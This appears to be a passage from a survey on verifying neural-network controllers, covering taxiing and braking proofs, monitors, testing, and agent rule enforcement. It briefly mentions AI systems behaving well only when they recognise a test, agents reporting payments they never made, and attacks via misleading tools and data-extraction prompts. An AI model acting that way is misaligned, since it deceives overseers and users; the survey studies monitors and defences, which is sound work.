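Katz and colleagues collected images from 10,000 positions and headings on one 200-metre stretch of runway in the X-Plane flight simulator. They used the images to train a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Proof tools handle that generator's layers poorly, so they trained a simpler network, with four layers of 256 ReLUs, to copy its output. They then joined this simpler network to the control network. The combined network has four inputs: offset, heading and two latent values for other variation, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible.

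A verification tool bounded the steering angle for each of 16,384 boxes of offset and heading, covering all states in the box and all permitted latent values. For an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the region enclosing its possible states shrank towards the centre and stopped changing after 16 seconds. This proves that the modelled aircraft then stays in that central region for as long as it taxis. The proof allows the latent values to take any permitted value at every step, so it also covers sequences of images that no real taxi run would produce.

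This is not a proof of Boeing's 1.5 m requirement, because the property sets no distance in metres. The 16 seconds is the time at which one particular enclosure stopped changing, not a measurement of how quickly the aircraft steers. When Cai and colleagues applied the same method to the same starts, the enclosure stopped changing at 22 seconds, with 661 boxes left. With their tightest method, it stopped at 26 seconds, with 240 left. On a grid with boxes twice as wide and twice as high, the original method could no longer prove that the aircraft stays on the runway, but the tightest one still could. The aircraft and its controller were the same in both analyses.

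Katz and colleagues trained the generator with latent values between −1 and 1. After looking at their first verification results, they kept only values between −0.8 and 0.8, because the generator often produced images with visible defects near the ends of the original range. This removed 36% of the latent combinations. The cut is reasonable because we can't learn anything about real runways from a failure on a defective image, but it could also remove the only generated images that resemble some real ones.

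To check for this, Katz and colleagues measured recall, the share of training images that have a generated image within a chosen distance. For each training image, an optimiser searches the latent values for the nearest generated image at the same offset and heading. The distance is Euclidean, the square root of the summed squared pixel differences, so turning a single pixel from white to black is a distance of 1. They report that the cut did not significantly worsen recall. The measure also exposed an alternative generator that left out large parts of the centreline dashes.

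A good recall score does not extend the proof to real images, because it is calculated from the images the generator was trained on, which come from a single stretch of runway. Even a small distance between generated and real images can be harmful. In the study by Julian and colleagues, changes of at most 0.035 per pixel were enough to steer the aircraft off the runway. Over 128 pixels, that is a distance of at most 0.40. Akinwande and colleagues compared the generator with 1,002 real frames, with the latent values set to zero, and their figures work out to a typical distance of 0.46. An optimiser chose the harmful changes in the first study, so a generator's ordinary errors of similar size may or may not be dangerous.

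Estornell and colleagues model images with geometry instead of a learned generator, so no generator error remains. They divide a picture into objects, such as the two arms of a double pendulum, and describe how each object moves when the state changes. If an arm's angle is between 45 and 50 degrees, for example, geometry gives linear bounds on every pixel, which the proof then uses. The method has worked on simple simulated tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. Someone must specify every object and how it moves, which would be hard for shadows and skid marks on a runway.

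### The braking benchmark

Cai and colleagues also built a harder test. A car approaches a stopped vehicle, a network estimates the distance from a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels, and a controller sets the brakes 20 times a second. The property to check is that the car stops before hitting the vehicle. The researchers divided distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells and ran 5,000 simulations in each. Failures occurred in 3,463 cells.

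Analysing one step at a time proved no cell safe, even for a car that was almost stationary and nearly 60 m away, because of the grid. At speeds below 0.3 m/s, the car moves at most 1.5 cm in one step, but the enclosure then touches the next cell, which is 60 cm wide. The analysis must then include every position in that cell, and after about a hundred steps the enclosure reaches the obstacle. Combining three steps proved 2,669 cells safe and left 3,868 undecided. Updating the brakes only 10 times a second reduced the undecided share from 38.7% to 7.4% but made the car brake slightly worse, so a system can become easier to verify while its performance declines.

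In September 2026 Akinwande and colleagues resolved every cell. They found at least one failing start in 3,464 cells and proved the other 6,536 safe. Backward analysis decided 3,774 of the proved cells. It follows the car forward for part of the run, then encloses all the states from which a collision is still possible and shows that the car cannot be in any of them. Ordinary forward analysis proved 2,208 cells, and better slopes and further splitting proved another 551. The whole calculation took 1,043 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor), all but about 13 of them on cells that the earlier method had left open. Akinwande and colleagues compare this with 374 GPU-hours for Cai and colleagues, but that figure is for the easier controller, which updates 10 times a second.

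A cell can be falsified even if the network is not at fault. The benchmark's motion equations limit deceleration to 7.9 m/s², so a car at 30 m/s needs about 57 m to stop. By the same calculation, roughly 3,300 of the 10,000 cells contain starting states from which even full braking cannot stop the car in time. The controller can be responsible for only about 200 of the falsified cells.

The proof covers all states in a cell but very few images. Cai and colleagues list the generator's four latent inputs as draws from a standard normal distribution, but the analysis restricts each input to within 0.01 of zero. Only about four in a billion sets of four draws fall entirely within that range, so for each distance the proof covers little more than a single image with slight variations. The images are also poor. Akinwande and colleagues compared them with frames from the driving simulator CARLA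 and scored them at 0.449 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. They rendered those frames themselves, and the generator's training images are unpublished, so part of the mismatch may come from different scenery.

For colour images, Akinwande and colleagues trained their own image model with one latent input, the height of the sun, which ranges from the horizon to directly overhead. An engineer can understand a guarantee over that range, unlike one over four abstract numbers. The model's similarity score was 0.823, compared with 0.489 for the earlier colour generator, which was too large to verify in the memory of one processor. With the new model, they proved 4,677 cells safe and falsified 3,498 in 550 GPU-hours. Another 1,825 are unresolved, nearly all because the program has not analysed them yet. They estimate that finishing the analysis would bring the total to about 3,600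 GPU-hours.

The colour result does not cover weather, other traffic or any town except the one where the training images were collected. It also relies on a simpler perception network than the one in the published benchmark, which uses attention, a mechanism that lets a network relate distant parts of an image. In a separate test with 10 GPU-hours per network, 120 cells were proved for the simpler network and 10 for an attention network of the published size. The attention network was more accurate, with an average error of 0.17 m compared with 0.38 m for the simpler one, but it was much harder to verify.

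In both the taxiing and braking models, the vehicle follows its motion equations exactly, with no wind, slope or wet surface. A proof that allowed for these disturbances would have to start from larger enclosures at every step.

### Error rates as transition probabilities

A proof can also establish a probability. Păsăreanu and colleagues sorted offsets into five classes and headings into three, then counted how often Boeing's full network mistook one class for another. Of 7,035 images in which the aircraft pointed straight ahead, the network classified 4,748 as straight, so the model gives a correct heading estimate a probability of 0.675 in that state. At each step, the model uses such probabilities to draw an offset class and a heading class, and a simplified controller and aircraft determine the next state from them.

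The first two steps can be worked out by hand. An aircraft on the centreline pointing straight ahead should continue straight, but at the published error rates, the controller does so with a probability of only 0.61. It turns right with a probability of 0.27 and left with 0.12. After a wrong turn to the right, the probability of a second one is 0.037, and this counts as exceeding the heading limit of 35 degrees. The chance of violating the limit within two steps is therefore about 0.27 × 0.037, or 1%. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, does this calculation over all possible paths in less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps. The result is exact for the Markov chain, but much of the calculated probability comes from the coarse classes, in which two turns already exceed 35 degrees.

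*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* builds separate chains for bright and dark images. The error is excessive deviation from the centreline during 40 steps. These are the highest probabilities of an error for an aircraft that starts on the centreline, pointing straight, with a probability of at least 90%:

| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Probability of an error |
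|---|---|---|
| bright | bright | 3.0% |
| bright | dark | 32.3% |
| dark | bright | 36.8% |
| dark | dark | 55.1% |
| light drawn anew at each step | light drawn anew at each step | 30.7% |

The last row is for a single chain built from all the images. Its result, 30.7%, is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one.

The paper also has a rule for conditions whose order is not known in advance. If every stretch fails with probability at most ε from any permitted distribution of states, and the surviving runs again have a permitted distribution, then k stretches in any order fail with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. The worked example contains an error that doesn't affect the rule. It gives ε = 0.15 for two states with failure probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, but a permitted distribution with 70% in the first state gives a failure probability of 0.17.

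Păsăreanu and colleagues model the errors in offset and heading as independent. The bright and dark chains avoid this assumption by counting the two errors jointly. All the chains assume that every image is a fresh random draw for its state, and that images in use follow the same distribution as the images behind the error counts. The first assumption is less realistic, because consecutive images on a runway are nearly identical. A chain built from error counts redraws the error at random at every step, even when the real error persists, like the constant 2 m error in the earlier example.

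Păsăreanu and colleagues add a guard that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong, takes another image, and gives up after ten rejections in a row. The guard rejects 17.9% of images. If rejections were independent, the probability of ten in a row would be 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But if a shadow causes one rejection, the next nine images will probably contain the same shadow, so ten in a row could be far more likely.

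The error rates are also estimates from a finite number of images. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to compute confidence intervals for the final probabilities, but could not go beyond four steps within two hours. Even then, they had to leave out confusions that never occurred in the data. For example, the network never mistook one sideways heading for the opposite one in 2,101 images, but the true rate of that error could still be up to 0.14% at 95% confidence. For three steps, including such confusions made very little difference.

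### Exact proofs and inexact computers

A verifier is sound if every property it proves is true of the model. The mathematics behind these methods is sound for real numbers, but computers round the results of their calculations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 equals 100,000,000, so adding 100,000,000 to 1 and then subtracting it again gives 0. The order of additions therefore affects the result, and a graphics processor may use a different order from the one the verifier assumed.

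Akinwande and colleagues computed their bounds in 32-bit arithmetic and state that they do not claim soundness against their software's rounding errors. Their 6,536 proved cells therefore count as proved only if no rounding error changed a verdict. They checked for such errors by comparing results with 64-bit calculations, which makes an undetected error less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Rounding can invalidate a proof. In 2021 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found images that violated guarantees a verifier had given for trained networks. In 2025 Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity argued that even a verifier that rounds all its own bounds safely may be wrong about the deployed network, because it encloses the result of exact arithmetic, which is not what the deployed program computes. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the additions and behave differently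 in use, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks. Ordinary networks contain no such mechanism, and a proof that holds with a margin well above the rounding error is much safer than one that barely holds.

Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. In VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for neural-network verifiers, a tool that reports a violation must supply the violating input, which the organisers can check. Tools supply nothing comparable for a proof, so the organisers notice a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, which discourages guessing. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which Cai and colleagues used for the braking car, won every edition from 2021 to 2025. These wins show that it solves many problems quickly, but they are only indirect evidence that its proofs are correct. In 2024, Xingjian Zhou and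 colleagues tested correctness directly by building networks with counterexamples that ordinary searches miss, and found bugs in leading verifiers.

The competition mostly tests single networks, and verification of closed-loop systems is less advanced. Cai and colleagues note that the networks in the 2023 competition for neural-network control systems generally had a few dozen neurons. Probabilistic tools also have numerical problems. For one property with a probability of around one in a million, Păsăreanu and colleagues obtained confidence intervals that did not widen steadily as the confidence level rose. They suspect that the optimisation software inside FACT is the cause.

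A verifier requires less trust if its proofs can be checked independently. In 2022 Omri Isac, Clark Barrett and colleagues extended the verifier Marabou to produce a certificate with each proof, which a much simpler program can check. If an error in the verifier leads to a false proof, the certificate fails the check. The certificates cover single ReLU networks, and none of the taxiing or braking proofs has one.

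## How far sampled checks fall short of proof

A system that passes every test run in a simulator may still be unsafe for three reasons. Runs that nobody tried may fail, the real system may behave differently from the simulated one, and the property being checked may not express what people wanted. A formal proof removes the first problem because it covers every behaviour of the model, but it doesn't address the other two.

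The braking benchmark from the previous section illustrates both. Its property requires a car to stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. Unlike the trained controller, a controller that always brakes fully would satisfy this from every start where stopping is possible, but it would make the car useless for driving. The proof also concerns images from a learned generator, which may differ from those a real camera produces.

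Which gap matters most depends on how much each could add to the failure rate. Suppose tests show that a car fails in at most 0.1% of simulated runs, and engineers estimate that another 1% of real runs fail because of something the simulator leaves out. The total is at most 1.1%, and a proof about the simulated car would reduce it only to 1%, so the engineers would gain more from improving the simulator. The proof would be much more valuable if the simulator were very accurate, or if someone were deliberately looking for the 0.1% of runs that fail.

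The methods described so far support these conclusions:

| Result | What it establishes | What it is about | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation found | The property can fail | The system or simulator that produced the run | The run is reproducible and its conditions are permitted |
| Statistical bound | The property fails with probability below ε, at a stated confidence | The system or simulator that produced the runs, under one distribution of conditions | The runs are independent, their conditions follow the operating distribution, and the stopping rule is valid |
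| Calibrated surrogate | The property holds with probability at least 1 − ε, on average over a region | The system that produced the calibration runs | The surrogate's lowest prediction is correct, the calibration runs are new to the surrogate, and conditions in use follow the same distribution |
| Proof | No behaviour violates the property | The stated model | The verifier is sound; applying the result to the real system also requires the model to include every behaviour that matters |

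All four concern the property as written, so a faulty formula affects each of them.

### Comparing samples with proofs

Researchers can measure what sampling misses only on a problem where they have both sampled runs and a proof. In the braking benchmark, Akinwande and colleagues sampled 5,000 random starts per cell, added a targeted search, and then proved that every cell in which they had found no failure was safe. They had therefore missed no unsafe cell, while the earlier sampling by Cai and colleagues had missed one.

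This problem suits sampling because each cell covers only 0.6 m of distance and 0.3 m/s of speed, and the images hardly vary. A shorter distance or a higher speed generally makes a collision more likely, so the unsafe starts in a cell probably lie together in one corner. If they fill 0.1% of the cell, 5,000 random starts have a 99.3% chance of including at least one unsafe one.

The same number of runs can easily miss a failing region when there are more conditions. Suppose a system fails only when every condition lies within a particular tenth of its range. With two conditions, the failing region is 1% of the space, and 5,000 random runs are practically certain to hit it. With six conditions, the region is a millionth of the space, and 5,000 runs have a 0.5% chance of hitting it.

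An adversary makes random sampling even less informative. In a simple example, a network takes a 128-pixel image, and its output moves one unit up or down when any pixel changes by a small fixed amount. An adversary who chooses the direction of every change can move the output by 128 units. Random changes mostly cancel and typically move it by about 11, and the chance that they move it at least 64 units in the harmful direction is less than one in 100 million. Real networks are not this simple, but Julian and colleagues saw a similar difference with the small TaxiNet, where chosen pixel changes drove the aircraft off course and random ones of the same strength did not. A statistical bound based on random noise therefore does not apply to an attacker, but a proof that covers all permitted noise does.

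### Testing and proof on industrial models

Nejati, Gaaloul and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Model Testing and Model Checking for Finding Requirements Violations*, compared the two approaches on models built in Simulink, a graphical language for designing controllers and simulating the machines they control. An aerospace and defence company supplied 11 models with 92 requirements. The company had inserted faults of kinds it had met before, without revealing where.

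For testing, the researchers used hill climbing, a search that changes the inputs slightly and keeps each change that lowers the STL margin. They ran 30 searches of up to 150 steps each for every requirement. For proof, they used QVTrace, a commercial model checker. It translates the model and the negation of the property into logical formulas, then uses a solver to check whether both can be true at once. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, the property holds.

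Testing found 40 violations. QVTrace found 23 of these and no others, and it proved 41 requirements. Neither method decided the remaining 11 requirements: six for an autopilot, two for a pair of connected liquid tanks, two for a small neural network and one for a program that distributes control commands.

Among the 81 decided requirements, testing again missed no violations, but this was partly luck. Three of the 40 violations each appeared in only one of the 30 searches. If each search has a 1 in 30 chance of finding a violation, 30 searches will all miss it 36% of the time.

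QVTrace took 0.63 seconds on average to complete a proof, while a single search took 5.8 minutes. Nejati and colleagues therefore recommend trying the model checker first and testing whatever it can't decide.

When QVTrace could not produce a full proof, it checked the model for a limited number of time steps. For eight requirements on the liquid tanks, it confirmed that no violation occurs within a bound of fewer than 270 steps. Testing then found violations at around 500 and 1,000 steps. Both results are correct, but a report that left out the bound would be misleading.

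QVTrace could not translate the autopilot until someone removed the wind and replaced continuous calculations with discrete ones. A proof about the simplified autopilot would cover every run, but only for flight in still air. Simplifying a model enough to allow a proof can therefore make the model less realistic.

The neural network had only two inputs and two hidden layers. QVTrace stopped after 33 and 14 minutes on the network's two requirements without completing a single time step, and testing found no violation of either. Specialised verifiers have since handled larger networks, including those in the taxiing and braking proofs, but Simulink models remain difficult. *Requirements-driven Slicing of Simulink Models Using LLMs* (2024) relied on testing because model checking is generally undecidable for such models and because it found the existing tools poorly suited to checking requirements.

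The braking and Simulink comparisons can show whether sampling missed a violation only where a proof succeeded. Proofs succeed mostly on simpler systems, where sampling probably works better too, so both comparisons probably understate how much sampling misses in general. How much it misses in systems too complex for proof remains unknown.

### The dispute over guaranteed safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, argues for extending proof from aircraft and cars to advanced AI in general. In their proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee may be a bound on a probability instead of a certainty.

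Advocates of formal proof argue that tests cannot give enough assurance for highly capable systems, which will meet situations that no test covered. A system might also behave well because it recognises a test. A proof about all its behaviours would not depend on how it acts when observed. Requiring a proof doesn't remove the gap between the model and the world, or between the proved property and the actual requirement, but it makes developers write down the model and the specification so that other people can examine them.

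Critics doubt that anyone can write these two documents well enough. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which a program could derive such proofs. Even with complete rules, the program would need accurate data about the initial conditions, and that data is very hard to obtain. Engineers have known about these limits for decades, and Dickson is puzzled that leading advocates mostly dismiss them.

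In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a maintainer of the software-testing library Hypothesis, argues that a specification ruling out biological harm would have to state what any molecule might do in a human body. Biologists do not yet know what much of human RNA does, and the calculations would involve quantum chemistry. Hatfield-Dodds compares the task to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

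Supporters reply that a useful world model need not be exact. It can give a range for anything uncertain, and the proof then covers the whole range. The taxiing proof did this by allowing any permitted image at every step. The range is hard to choose. A range that is too narrow may leave out what actually happens, but widening it too far makes the proof fail because the model then includes disasters that could never happen.

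Supporters also expect AI to do much of the work. In the original design of Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), AI assistants would help people write and review world models and specifications. Some supporters accept many of the critics' specific points but think the slow adoption of formal methods so far is a poor guide to future adoption, because AI systems are becoming much better at mathematics and the threats are growing.

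Better mathematics would make proofs easier, but experiments would still be needed to learn what an unknown molecule does, and people would still have to decide which effects are acceptable. The critics' case is therefore strongest for open-ended harms to people and weakest for software, where the source code already defines most of the behaviour to be proved.

ARIA has since moved towards software, although it gave a different reason. It had planned to fund a single team to develop the machine-learning part of the programme from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists a budget of £18 million. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped the selection because Dalrymple, who then led the programme, thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be chosen, since frontier models would soon have many of the required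 capabilities anyway.

Nora Ammann now directs the programme, and Dalrymple has become its technical adviser. Ammann's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, replaces the 2024 thesis. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme now focuses on a broader set of mathematical tools and on applying them to cybersecurity. ARIA says the core mission is still to build a mathematical assurance toolkit for AI. Success in cybersecurity would show that AI can make proofs about software practical, but would not answer the objection about biology. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI tools that produce verified software but does not consider them a substitute for work on AI safety.

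### Proving some parts and testing the rest

An engineer who can't prove a whole system may still be able to prove parts of it and use the simulation time on the rest. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this. The engineer divides the system into components and writes a contract for each, stating what it guarantees and under which conditions. The evidence for a contract can be a statistical bound from simulations, an assumption such as a manufacturer's specification, or a proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The tool combines the contracts and lists the evidence behind the final result.

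In the first case study, a car must stay more than 5 m behind the car in front, and neither travels faster than 5.4 m/s (about 19 km/h). A radar, a laser and a camera with a neural network each estimate the distance, and the car uses the median of the three estimates. The argument combines these pieces of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The radar is accurate to 0.1 m if the car in front is at least 1.8 m wide | Assumed |
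| The laser is accurate to 0.1 m without rain or snow | Assumed |
| The filter returns the median of the three estimates | Proved |
| The car brakes fully if the estimated distance is too small | Proved |
| Full braking slows the car by a stated amount | Assumed to hold with 99% probability |
| The speedometer is correct | Assumed |
| The estimated distance is accurate to 0.1 m in other conditions | Tested |

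If the radar and laser are both accurate to 0.1 m, so is the median of the three distance estimates, whatever the camera network outputs. Both sensors are within their specified conditions in 35% of scenes, which therefore need no simulation. Of the 3,643 valid runs on the remaining 65%, 197 had a distance error above 0.1 m.

Eight hours of simulation, combined with the sensor specifications, gave a final bound of 94.59% at 99.8% confidence. Testing the distance estimate in all conditions for the same time, without the specifications, gave a bound of 91.55%. With the specifications, the bound exceeded 91.55% within 15 minutes.

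These percentages probably understate the car's safety. A run counts as a failure as soon as the distance error exceeds 0.1 m, even if the car still keeps well over 5 m away. Testing the 5 m rule directly might have given a higher bound, but the comparison does not include that test.

In the second case study, a drone flies along a wall in wind. It must stay more than 1 m from the wall and the floor, and move closer whenever it is too far from either. Vin and colleagues simulated the whole drone for eight hours and saw no failure in 1,752 runs. By the zero-failure formula, the success probability is at least 99.61% at 99.9% confidence.

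With ScenicProver, proofs and assumptions covered the 53% of scenes with good satellite reception and moderate wind. The researchers sampled 3,718 scenes, counted the 1,980 that were covered as passes without simulating them, and simulated the other 1,738. None of the simulated scenes failed, and the upper bound on the failure probability fell from 0.39% to 0.19%.

The share of scenes covered by proofs and assumptions limits this gain. Covering half the scenes roughly halves the upper bound on the failure probability, and reducing it a hundredfold would require covering 99%. The covered scenes are usually the easy ones, such as those with dry weather and light wind, so extending the proofs becomes harder as the share grows.

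Vin and colleagues wrote the car's Lean proofs by hand, which took significant time. Claude Code, an AI programming tool, wrote the drone's proofs in a few minutes. This was safe because ScenicProver generates the statements to be proved and Lean rejects any proof that contains an error. The engineer still has to check that the contracts specify the right properties.

The final bound is no more reliable than the assumptions behind it. If a manufacturer overstates the accuracy of its laser, ScenicProver will not find the error, because it skips the scenes in which the manufacturer's specification applies. Simulating some of these scenes anyway would be a sensible precaution, and testing the laser itself would be better. Vin and colleagues also state that their test results hold for the simulated system, and they leave the differences between it and the real system to future work.

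The method also helps when developers retrain a network often. Changing one component invalidates all earlier tests of the whole system, but with separate contracts the engineer needs to repeat only the checks that involve that component.

### Monitors and fallbacks

A runtime monitor checks properties while the system is in use and can hand control to a simpler fallback when something goes wrong. Because it observes the actual run, its designers do not have to predict every condition in advance. However, the system is safe only if the monitor can detect the danger early enough and has a safe fallback to switch to.

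For the taxiing aircraft, He and colleagues designed a switch that sits between the full TaxiNet network and the steering controller. The design was inspired by ASTM F3269, an industry standard for monitoring complex aircraft functions. Normally the switch passes the network's estimates to the controller. If the monitor R2U2 detects a violation of an important property, the switch selects a fallback, which could be dead reckoning (estimating the position from the aircraft's speed and direction) or stopping the aircraft and contacting a remote operator. The researchers do not report how reliably the switch works or how much warning it gives.

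#### Sensing

This monitor checks the network's own estimates of position and heading. In the earlier example of a network that always reads the cross-track error 2 m too high, the aircraft settles 2 m off the centreline, where the estimate is zero. A monitor that checks the estimate against a 1.5 m limit would not detect this deviation.

Detecting this error requires a separate source of information. He and colleagues allow for redundant sensors and pilot input, and say that a more realistic study would include GPS and runway maps. The monitor's measurements must also be accurate enough to check the property. For example, a GPS receiver with a 3 m error cannot reliably check a 1.5 m limit.

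#### Warning time

A monitor needs a stricter limit than the property itself, so that there is time to detect the problem, switch to the fallback and complete the manoeuvre before the property fails. It should also ignore some brief errors, because the controller can correct many of them and false alarms make the system less useful. He et al., for example, tolerate heading estimates that are outside the permitted range for less than 2 seconds.

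The alarm for a large heading error is meant to sound after 10 seconds. Suppose the aircraft starts on the centreline, travels at 5 m/s and holds a heading error of 10 degrees. It drifts sideways at 0.87 m/s, so after 10 seconds it is 8.7 m from the centreline. If the runway edge is at 10 m, only 1.3 m remains. Braking at 1 m/s² takes another 12.5 m, during which the aircraft moves 2.2 m further sideways and leaves the runway, even though the alarm worked as intended. An alarm after 5 seconds would have left ample room to stop.

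#### The fallback

The fallback must be safe in every state where it may take over. Stopping is usually safe for an aircraft on an empty taxiway, but not on a runway where another aircraft is about to land. Dead reckoning works only for a short time. If the heading measurement is off by 1 degree, an aircraft travelling at 5 m/s drifts 1.5 m in 17 seconds.

A fallback is often simple enough to prove correct. In the ScenicProver car, the fallback is a proved filter that overrides the throttle and applies full braking when the estimated distance is too small. But the filter relies on the same distance estimate as the rest of the car, so the researchers still had to test that estimate.

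#### Predicting a violation

An ordinary monitor often cannot give a verdict before the end of a run, because a property such as "always within 1.5 m" may hold so far and fail in the next second. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses a predictor, such as a recurrent neural network, to forecast the rest of the run. Its first method bounds the error in the predicted margin by comparing predicted and actual margins on calibration runs.

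Suppose that, 5 seconds into a run, the monitor predicts a final margin of 0.6 m. If the calibration runs show that such predictions are too high by at most 0.4 m with 95% probability, the final margin will be at least 0.2 m with that probability. If the predicted margin were 0.3 m instead, the lower limit would be −0.1 m, and the monitor would issue a warning.

The second method bounds the errors in the predicted future states and calculates the lowest margin consistent with those bounds. This can help an engineer see when and where the violation might occur. But bounding each future step separately takes far more calibration runs, as it does for whole traces. Lindemann and colleagues tried their methods on a simulated F-16 aircraft and a self-driving car.

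The guarantee depends on operating conditions matching those of the calibration runs. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) later addressed conditions that differ. The 95% also applies only to a prediction at one chosen moment, so a monitor that makes a new prediction every second has many more chances to be wrong during a run.

A monitor can satisfy a 95% guarantee over all runs and still miss every failure. If the system fails in 3% of runs, a monitor that misses all of them can still be right in the other 97%. An engineer can bound the share of missed failures by calibrating the warning threshold on failing runs alone. Nineteen failing runs are enough to catch a new failure with 95% probability, provided it comes from the same distribution. But if the system fails only once in 1,000 runs, collecting 19 failures takes about 19,000 runs.

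## Language-model agents: action logs, simulated environments and learned judges

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a database or sending a payment, and software tools carry them out. Each result goes back into the model's input, so the model and its tools form a closed loop. The trace of a run is a log of messages, tool calls and results. Most properties checked on these logs concern which events occur and in what order.

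### No payment before confirmation

An agent that pays people on a user's behalf might have the requirement "no payment before confirmation". It is safer to formalize this as "whenever a payment occurs, some earlier step contains a confirmation" than as the more obvious "no payment until confirmation". The "until" formula requires a confirmation to happen at some point, so it is false on a log in which the user declines and the agent pays nobody.

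| Step | Logged event | Any earlier confirmation | Matching confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent proposes paying Ana $100 | | |
| 2 | The user confirms | | |
| 3 | Payment of $100 to Ana | satisfied | satisfied |
| 4 | The agent proposes paying Ben $40 | | |
| 5 | Payment of $40 to Ben | satisfied | violated |

The simple rule accepts the payment to Ben because of the confirmation at step 2, which was for Ana. The stricter rule in the last column requires each payment to have its own confirmation for the same person and amount. It would also catch an agent that pays Ana twice after a single confirmation. The engineer still has to decide whether a second attempt after a failed call counts as a second payment.

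A program can determine the order of events exactly, but deciding whether a message is a confirmation can require judgement. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a customer who first asks for the total, then asks whether anything has changed and tells the agent to confirm the order if it's all good. This confirmation is conditional, so someone has to judge whether the condition is met. A confirmation button avoids this problem because pressing it creates a definite event in the log. Payment events should come from the payment service, since an agent can report a payment it hasn't made.

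The rule has no useful margin because a payment either has a matching confirmation or it doesn't. A search for violations therefore has as little guidance as it had with the first-gear requirement.

### Rules that block an action

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for rules that a program checks before the agent acts. Each rule has a trigger, conditions and a response. In one example, a money transfer triggers the rule, and if the recipient is not a family member, the program asks the user. The program is therefore a runtime monitor with a fallback.

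In tests with a simulated household robot, the rules stopped every dangerous instruction in ten categories of hazard. Without the rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category. With them, the share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. However, the researchers wrote the rules from the test set's descriptions of the risks. The result therefore shows that the rule language can express known hazards, but it provides little evidence about hazards nobody has listed.

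Wang and colleagues report catching over 90% of risky cases from an agent that writes and runs code. Their counts add up to 333 flagged programs out of 422 that the agent tried to run, or 79%. The rate rises to 91%, probably the published figure, if two categories are excluded because the agent's code turned out not to contain the fault. After inspection, they judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run.

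OpenAI's o1 model also wrote rules for the household robot. The paper reports 95.56% as the rules' precision in one place and as the share of risky cases they stopped in another. These are different quantities, and the recall of 70.96% suggests that the rules missed many risky cases. One rule banned all pouring, which also stopped the robot from watering a plant.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C, a program whose rule language has a "before" operator for specifying the order of actions. It checks each proposed tool call against the log so far and makes the model try again if the call would break a rule. On τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, conformance to the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The agents also completed slightly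 more tasks. Open-weight models using AgentSpec's rules reached 82.27% conformance, although Kamath and colleagues set up that comparison themselves.

The 100% follows from Agent-C's design, which blocks every call that breaks a formula, and is not evidence that the formulas match the shop's policies. One policy lets the agent identify a customer by email or by name and postcode, but the printed formula accepts only an email lookup, so it would reject customers identified by name and postcode. Another policy allows refunds to an existing gift card, but the printed condition checks only that the payment method's name contains "gift_card", not that the card exists or belongs to the customer. Unless the refund tool makes those checks, a wrong refund would count as conforming.

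### Simulated users and tools

Developers can't try out an unfinished agent on real customers and bank accounts, so they test it in a surrogate environment with simulated tools and simulated users, who are often played by another language model. An agent can pass these tests because the simulation never creates the situations in which it would fail. For example, if every simulated user confirms a payment at once, the test won't catch an agent that would have paid without waiting for confirmation. The test also can't show whether an agent would pay twice after a timeout if the simulated payment service never times out.

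Many agents pick tools from public registries, where anyone can publish one. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, tested how well a language model chooses when some of the published tools are misleading. A search program shortlists ten tools from a pool of 300, and the model chooses one. The test adds five misleading tools and, in each of ten rounds, replaces them with new ones adapted to the model's previous choice. After 1,000 trials, the probability that the model chose a suitable tool in all ten rounds was at most about 20%, at 95% confidence, for each of two types of misleading tool.

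That figure depends heavily on the property, because one wrong choice in ten rounds fails the whole trial. If the rounds were independent, a model that chose correctly 85% of the time would pass only 20% of trials. The inserted tools are also a stress test, so 20% is not an estimate of success in an ordinary registry.

Bounds of this kind are called statistical certificates and use the Clopper-Pearson interval described earlier. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lumos* that these certificates are the strongest guarantees attainable for current language models, because formal proof does not scale to such large networks and companies keep their models' parameters private. Lumos is a language for describing a distribution of prompts. The engineer links related situations or questions in a graph, and the program turns randomly drawn parts of it into prompts.

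Chaudhary and colleagues used it to find that Qwen-VL, a model that reads images, answers safely in at most 10% of generated driving scenes with a right turn in the rain. They also found, at 95% confidence, that a small Qwen-3 model reveals private email information with a probability of at least 24% under prompts designed to extract it. Both results apply to the generated prompts, which may or may not resemble real requests.

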